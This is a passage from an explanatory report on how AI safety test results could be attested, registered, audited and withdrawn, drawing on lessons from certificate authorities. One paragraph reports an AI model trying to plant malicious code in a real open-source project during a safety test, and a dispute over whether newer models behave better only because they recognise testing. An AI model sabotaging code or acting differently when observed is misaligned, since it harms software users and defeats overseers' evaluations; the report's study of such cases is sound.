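Anthropic's internal system helps protect the company from intruders. The October update does not mention any signature that customers can check, so the system doesn't yet protect them from a dishonest provider.

A published hash is more useful if attested hardware enforces it. Tinfoil (2026) stores a model's weights in a Merkle tree and publishes the root, which anyone can recalculate for an open model. The hardware's attestation report ties the running server to that root. Cai and colleagues measured a throughput loss of less than 3% for a small model in a trusted execution environment on a busy server, so this method adds far less overhead than a zero-knowledge proof. But customers have to trust the chip maker and anyone with physical access to the server.

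Birch could also place a copy of its weights in escrow with a third party. Another evaluator could then check the copy against the published hash and repeat Alder's test years later, even if Birch had withdrawn the model or gone bankrupt. If the model is secret, the copy could also provide the reference answers that outsiders lack. The weakness is that the third party would have to protect weights that are extremely valuable to thieves. Escrow would not by itself show which model was answering the hospital, so someone would still have to compare or recompute the answers.

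### What counts as the same model

All these methods assume that Alder and the hospital agree on what "the model" is. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* discusses a case where they might not. Anthropic had set up a hidden measure to make Claude Fable less helpful with requests about developing frontier language models. After public anger, it began visibly sending requests flagged by a classifier to an older model, Opus 4.8.

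Hidden measures of this kind can make changes that matter to customers without altering the weights, so a proof based only on the weights would pass. The visible arrangement sends some customers an answer from different weights. Anthropic tells them about the switch, but a proof against Fable's commitment, a hash of its weights, would still fail.

Song's design uses a broader identifier, which covers the weights, their number format, hidden prompts and the rule for choosing tokens. Even this leaves gaps:

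| What Birch changes | Hash of the weights | Song's identifier |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds the weights | Changes | Changes |
| Rewrites the hidden system prompt | Stays the same | Changes |
| Removes a filter that runs as a separate model | Stays the same | Stays the same, unless the filter has its own identifier |
| Connects a tool to a less reliable source of information | Stays the same | Stays the same |

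If Alder tested Birch's product with the filter on, the 2% figure Alder reported applies to the model and the filter together. Alder should list separate hashes for the weights, system prompt, filters, tool descriptions and settings, and say which ones its result depends on. A result for the weights alone would need fewer hashes, but the hospital would learn less about the product from it.

Strict matching also flags harmless changes. Many system prompts contain the date, so a hash of the full text would change every day. Birch could instead commit to a template with a blank for the date, as long as it can't put other instructions in the blank. Birch will also make real changes, perhaps every week, and most of them will hardly affect the rate of harmful answers, but nobody can be sure of that from the hashes. Alder can be reasonably sure if it reruns the 1,000 prompts, but somebody has to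 tell it about the change and pay for the new result.

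## Who may attest, where claims are registered and how they are withdrawn, 2026

Nobody decides which evaluators may vouch for AI models the way browser makers decide which CAs to trust, so the hospital has to judge for itself whether to trust Alder's signature. During 2026, researchers, legislators and AI companies proposed several ways to address this, which differ mainly in how much they rely on the developer's honesty.

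### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by what the auditors have to assume about the company:

| Level | Typical length and cost | What auditors assume | Ready (estimate from January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–600,000 | The company's statements are largely true | Already |
| 2, moderate | Months, about $1 million or more | The company is not actively deceiving them, and the areas they sample are typical | Early to mid-2026 |
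| 3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | Their monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | The company will take any opportunity to cheat | Possibly late 2027 |

The costs are loose guesses, and the dates for the top two levels assumed heavy investment starting soon.

Alder's 1,000 prompts would be one part of a level 1 audit. Auditors at this level might report that in three weeks they found no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. They could easily have missed an ability that takes skill to draw out, or a second model that Birch never mentioned. At level 2, auditors also interview staff, rerun a sample of the company's own tests and check that customers get the same model the auditors examined. They should notice if the company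 published only its best results, as companies did on Chatbot Arena, but they can't be expected to notice a long and careful deception.

An audit can also describe one product accurately but mislead readers about the company. Birch's public chatbot may be well controlled while its staff use a riskier version with wider permissions. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine whole companies. CrossCert's audit similarly left out some of the roots under which CrossCert could issue certificates.

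### Why the top two levels are out of reach

To rule out deception, auditors have to know that nobody has left anything out. This is very hard because an employee can switch off a safety feature or carry out a model's weights on a USB stick. Brundage and colleagues suggest paying whistleblowers and accounting for how all the company's chips are used, so that a large secret training run would show up as missing computing time.

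The evidence that would settle a question is often what the company most needs to protect. It helps to vet the auditors, to show each of them only part of the confidential information, and to use clean rooms like those Google and others have tried. Clean-room tests had covered only small models that nobody was selling when Brundage and colleagues wrote, so Google's pilots with Gemini in August were real progress.

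A company can change its systems at any moment, so auditors would have to watch them continuously. One idea is a data diode, a device that lets a small, agreed amount of information out of a data centre but no commands in.

Level 4 relies partly on hardware attestation, and its auditors assume that the machines' owner will cheat. DDRop showed that Intel's and AMD's server chips offer little protection against such an owner. To detect tampering, Brundage and colleagues would have auditors take sample chips apart and inspect sites at short notice, which nobody did at DigiNotar. Even so, the weakness in the chips makes late 2027 look optimistic.

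### An auditor of auditors

A developer that picks and pays its evaluator can favour a lenient one, as CAs could with their auditors. Brundage and colleagues say that payment must not depend on the result, but they consider this insufficient because an auditor may still soften a finding to win the next contract. They want research into other ways of paying auditors, and at level 3 someone other than the audited company would have to pay.

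They also propose a nonprofit to oversee the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The nonprofit would set standards that a government approves, inspect auditors' work, fine them and revoke their accreditation. Many of its board members would come from outside both AI and auditing, to limit the industry's influence.

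One of its methods would be to have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. Suppose Alder signs 40 results a year, four of them false, and the overseer repeats four chosen at random. The chance that all four come from the 36 honest results is:

(36 × 35 × 34 × 33) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.64

The overseer would therefore have about a 36% chance of catching Alder in one year and a 73% chance over three years, provided that repeating an audit reveals the fault. If Alder would lose its accreditation when caught, those odds should deter most evaluators. Repeating four level 1 audits would cost roughly $1.2 million to $2.4 million, a small sum for the AI industry.

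Several contributors to the proposal work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which could gain business if audits became compulsory. But they also want their own work inspected, which makes the proposal look less self-serving.

### Licensed evaluators or registered ones

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would make licences compulsory. According to BillTrack50, the very largest developers would undergo continuing assessments by licensed "independent verification organizations". According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), an earlier draft would have the director of the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) license and oversee these organizations.

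Supporters prefer licensed private evaluators to government testers because the science is immature. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that nobody can yet say when a model has had enough testing to count as safe. Fathom, which backs the bill, likes that evaluators could compete to improve their methods and that the government could revoke the licence of any evaluator whose work failed in practice. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, also welcomes the bill but warns that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent checks. The altered transcripts at OpenAI support the point about records.

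Anthropic favoured a lighter scheme in a draft bill that Politico published on 16 October. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the department could never set standards for them. He quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who expects evaluators to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

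The history of certificate authorities supports Bullock's view. Under Anthropic's draft, a developer could pick the most lenient evaluator, just as an attacker could pick the weakest of 600 certificate authorities. The draft's only rule on payment is one that Brundage and colleagues call insufficient.

The draft still has some merit. A government that licenses evaluators can also shut out those it dislikes, and Anthropic had reason to worry about arbitrary decisions after losing two models to export controls in June. Hashim himself attributes the draft to that experience and praises its provisions on company security.

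Evaluators would also have to notify the Commerce Department of an imminent risk within 72 hours. A similar duty could have made a large difference at DigiNotar. An outside security firm had confirmed by 27 July 2011 that the intruder had reached a CA server, so a report would have been due by 30 July, five days before the mass interception in Iran began.

A licence is no guarantee either. DigiNotar had one, and Dutch officials treated it as a reason not to check further. Licensing evaluators would help only if somebody also inspected their work and was prepared to remove them.

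Some states are acting without waiting for Congress. California's legislature approved a framework for independent assessments on 31 August, according to MLex's *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks* (2026). A bill in Illinois requires outside audits of whether companies follow their own safety policies, as Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reports. Such an audit can catch a company violating its policies, but a company whose policies require little can easily pass.

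### Self-policing, and the doubts about METR

The White House prefers to let the industry police itself. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) quotes an official who said that companies have the most expertise and should agree on what they want, and added that "these people are not 12-year-olds." Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese companies review each other's models. OpenAI published a voluntary scheme for reporting incidents, with outside auditors for complex cases. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI welcomed such openness but told Curi that goodwill was not enough.

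Self-policing has partly worked on the web because browser makers can refuse a CA's certificates and have little to lose by being strict. AI companies reviewing one another would all be in the CAs' position. They might be keen to find faults in a rival's models, but they could also go easy on a rival that would soon be reviewing theirs.

Some White House officials and AI executives think existing evaluators are too close to the companies. Critics single out METR. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee also recently left to work at METR. Critics also object to evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI risk.

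METR replies that it takes no funding from the leading AI companies, and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. The reply does not address personal ties, which are hard to avoid in such a small field. Brundage and colleagues propose that evaluators publish their affiliations and financial interests, and wait before moving between a developer and an auditor. If a long wait would exclude too many experts, a recent employee could do a narrow technical task instead of leading the audit.

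An evaluator also needs access that the developer can't withdraw. *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the UK's AI Security Institute, which had tested all of Anthropic's earlier frontier models before release. Anthropic did not explain why.

### Public registers for attestations

Certificate logs accept only certificates. In June 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published a general version, known as SCITT. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, wrote it with software in mind but say it suits statements about any product. Alder could use it as follows:

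1. Alder signs its result, along with an identifier for Birch's model.
2. It sends the statement to a register, which the standard calls a transparency service. The register checks Alder's signature and applies its own published rules for admission.
3. The register adds the statement to a record from which nobody can remove it unnoticed, such as a Merkle tree. It then returns a receipt, a signed proof that the entry is there.
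4. The hospital checks Alder's signature and the receipt, without having to contact the register.

A receipt is stronger than an older certificate log's promise, because the register has to add the entry first.

Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that registration proves only who made a statement, and that an evaluator can register some results and hold back others. They advise relying parties to reject any statement without a receipt from a register they trust, much as Chrome rejects unlogged certificates. That would stop Alder from showing the hospital an unregistered result, but Alder could still run the test ten times and register only the lowest count.

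The register's rules could help by barring any result unless Alder had registered a test plan beforehand, stating how many runs it would make. Brundage and colleagues recommend this practice, which is common in science. Alder could still try the test privately before registering the plan, so the overseer would also need to see Alder's computing records.

Registers of AI safety results are still mainly proposals. Brundage and colleagues imagine a public website that shows each company's policies, lead auditor and latest audit conclusions. The blog Data Leverage proposed in April 2026 to link four kinds of attestation: who contributed training data, who evaluated a model, which model produced an answer, and what people built with it. For example, a doctor could attest to reviewing 100 answers from a medical chatbot, and a patient could trace an answer back to that review.

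The blog describes the technology as relatively simple and the extra cost as the main drawback. It also recommends that governments approve a credible way of deciding who counts as a verifier. Without one, a register would issue the same kind of receipt to Alder as to an evaluator that Birch had made up.

A companion standard on how software communicates with a register is still in editing, according to the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page.

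### What has to stay secret

Clean rooms protect prompts and weights, but other information is sensitive too. Some questions about biological weapons, and especially their answers, would be dangerous to publish, and both companies would want to fix a newly found weakness before anyone else heard of it.

SCITT lets an evaluator register the hash of a statement instead of its text. Alder could later show the full statement to a regulator, who would compute the hash and see that nothing had changed. But a plain hash would not hide a short result. With 1,000 prompts there are only 1,001 possible counts, and an outsider could hash each one until a match appeared. To prevent this, Alder would have to add a long random number to the statement before hashing it.

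Even a register of hashes reveals some information. Certificate logs revealed the names of unannounced products, and a burst of new entries from Alder might show that one of its clients was about to release a model.

Most of the rest can be public. Customers can learn who ran the test, who paid for it, when it took place, what it covered and its level of assurance, without seeing a single prompt. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the company publish a summary and that the auditor attest that it is fair. The hospital would then at least know that a longer report existed and whom to ask about it.

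### Who would recognise a false result

Alder could find a forged result in its own name, and a doctor could find a record of a review that never happened, just as a bank can spot a certificate it never ordered. A false result that Alder had signed would look normal to outsiders. A second evaluator could expose it by repeating the test, if Birch allows access to the model and Alder shares the prompts. An employee of either company could report it, which is why rewards for whistleblowers matter more for AI than they did for certificates. Customers might notice only after the model had done harm. The overseer that Brundage and colleagues propose is the nearest substitute for the bank, since it would have the access to check a result and no reason to keep quiet.

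Experts can also disagree when they have all the evidence. Brinsa reports that in July, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. When the institute and Anthropic replayed the incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, while Anthropic's newer models did so between 0% and 13% of the time. Anthropic doubted that recognising a test explained the newer models' better behaviour. The institute thought this was unclear, since those models mention being tested far more often.

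Neither Anthropic nor the institute was dishonest, but an attestation that the newer models are safer would be true on Anthropic's reading and unproven on the institute's. A certificate is easier to judge because whether the bank requested it is a matter of fact. An AI attestation should therefore state what the evaluator measured and keep the interpretation separate, so that other experts can disagree with the conclusion without disputing the measurement.

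### Who would refuse the model

The federal proposals would leave a model on sale unless somebody shows that it is dangerous, whereas a browser accepts a site only if its certificate passes every check. According to BillTrack50, the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

Under Anthropic's draft, only a federal court could block a model, at the department's request. Stanciuc reports that the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. A forged test result would not be enough on its own. The court would also have to weigh how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model on sale. Anthropic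 has promised to rewrite the part of the draft that overrides state laws, but has not promised to change this part.

It makes sense to require strong evidence before banning a product that millions of people use, so these powers suit emergencies, and most faults in an attestation are not emergencies. For those faults, buyers are a closer equivalent to the browser. Brundage and colleagues want governments to demand an audit at a stated level before buying AI for health care or defence, and insurers to have a clearer role. Each buyer could set its own terms and refuse a model without proving that it was dangerous.

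The hospital alone has little influence over Birch. A cloud marketplace through which thousands of companies buy models would have far more, and its software could check signatures, receipts and expiry dates. But the large cloud companies also develop models or invest in companies that do, which gives them a conflict of interest much like Google's on the web.

Whoever takes on the role must also be willing to act against a large developer. Removing Symantec took about 19 months because so many sites depended on its certificates, and a certificate is much easier to replace than a model that a hospital has built into its records system.

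### How to withdraw a result

Suppose Alder discovers in June that its grading software missed harmful answers in Spanish. Under SCITT it can't delete the March result, but it can register a new statement about the same model that supersedes the old one. Other evaluators can also register statements that contradict Alder's, which helps when an attester is slow to correct itself. PricewaterhouseCoopers took more than three weeks to cancel DigiNotar's certification after the fraud became public.

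The March result keeps its valid signature and receipt, though, and Birch could go on showing it to customers. The receipt proves that the register contains the statement, but not that the statement is the latest one. A register could solve this by issuing a short-lived signed statement of which result is current, as The Update Framework does for software. SCITT leaves others to decide how to revoke Alder's key if it is stolen.

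Brundage and colleagues propose that certifications lapse automatically. A significant change to the model version, its safety settings or how customers reach it would suspend or downgrade the certification until an auditor had reviewed it. Brinsa would add changes to what the model is allowed to do, since an assistant that can send emails is much riskier than one that only drafts them.

Software could detect many such changes by comparing hashes, but experts have not agreed on which changes are significant. Comparing hashes also would not show that somebody had found a new way to draw out harmful answers.

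A fixed expiry date covers those cases. By the same reasoning as for stolen website keys, a 90-day limit would leave the hospital relying on an outdated result for 45 days on average. Rerunning 1,000 prompts every three months is cheap, but a level 1 audit that often would cost Birch over $1 million a year. Short expiry dates therefore suit automated tests, while things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, can be reviewed yearly.

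An overseer may also have to withdraw trust from an evaluator. If Alder had merely been careless, customers could keep relying on results it registered before a cut-off date, just as Chrome continued to accept Entrust's earlier certificates. The register's timestamps would prevent Alder from backdating new results the way WoSign backdated certificates. If Alder had lied, or could not tell which results a thief had signed, the overseer would have to withdraw every result at once, as happened with DigiNotar's certificates. Alder's clients, including Birch, would then need new tests at short notice, perhaps from evaluators who were fully booked.

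### Past failures and the AI designs that borrow their repairs

| Failure | Repair | AI design that adopts it | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar's forged certificates went unnoticed for weeks | Public logs and monitors | SCITT registers, and the log in *Attestable Audits* | False results that the evaluator signed itself |
| Auditors approved DigiNotar and WoSign | Mozilla refused one auditor's work | Licensed evaluators and an auditor of auditors | Neither exists yet at federal level in the US, and developers still choose and pay evaluators |
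| WoSign backdated certificates | Cut-offs based on log timestamps | Registration times in a public register | Results that an evaluator never registers |
| Browsers ignored missing revocation answers | Lists sent to browsers, and shorter certificates | Certifications that lapse when conditions change | No agreement on which changes matter, and no duty on customers to check |
| Thieves signed with stolen keys (Stuxnet, Microsoft) | Short-lived keys and a log of signatures | Model signing with Sigstore | Stolen accounts, and logs that nobody reads |
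| SolarWinds signed a program altered during its build | Repeated builds and signed provenance | Signed training records such as AICert's | Poisoned data, and training that nobody can repeat exactly |
| Researchers falsified reports from attested chips | Firmware updates and lists of approved machines | Clean rooms for confidential tests | An owner who can open the server |
| Companies published the best of many scores | Researchers proposed publishing every score | Test plans registered in advance | Private trial runs before registration |
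| Meta's ranked Llama 4 differed from the one it released | Publishing a hash of the tested model would have exposed this | Proofs and comparisons of a service's answers | Changes to filters and tools, and the cost of proving every answer |
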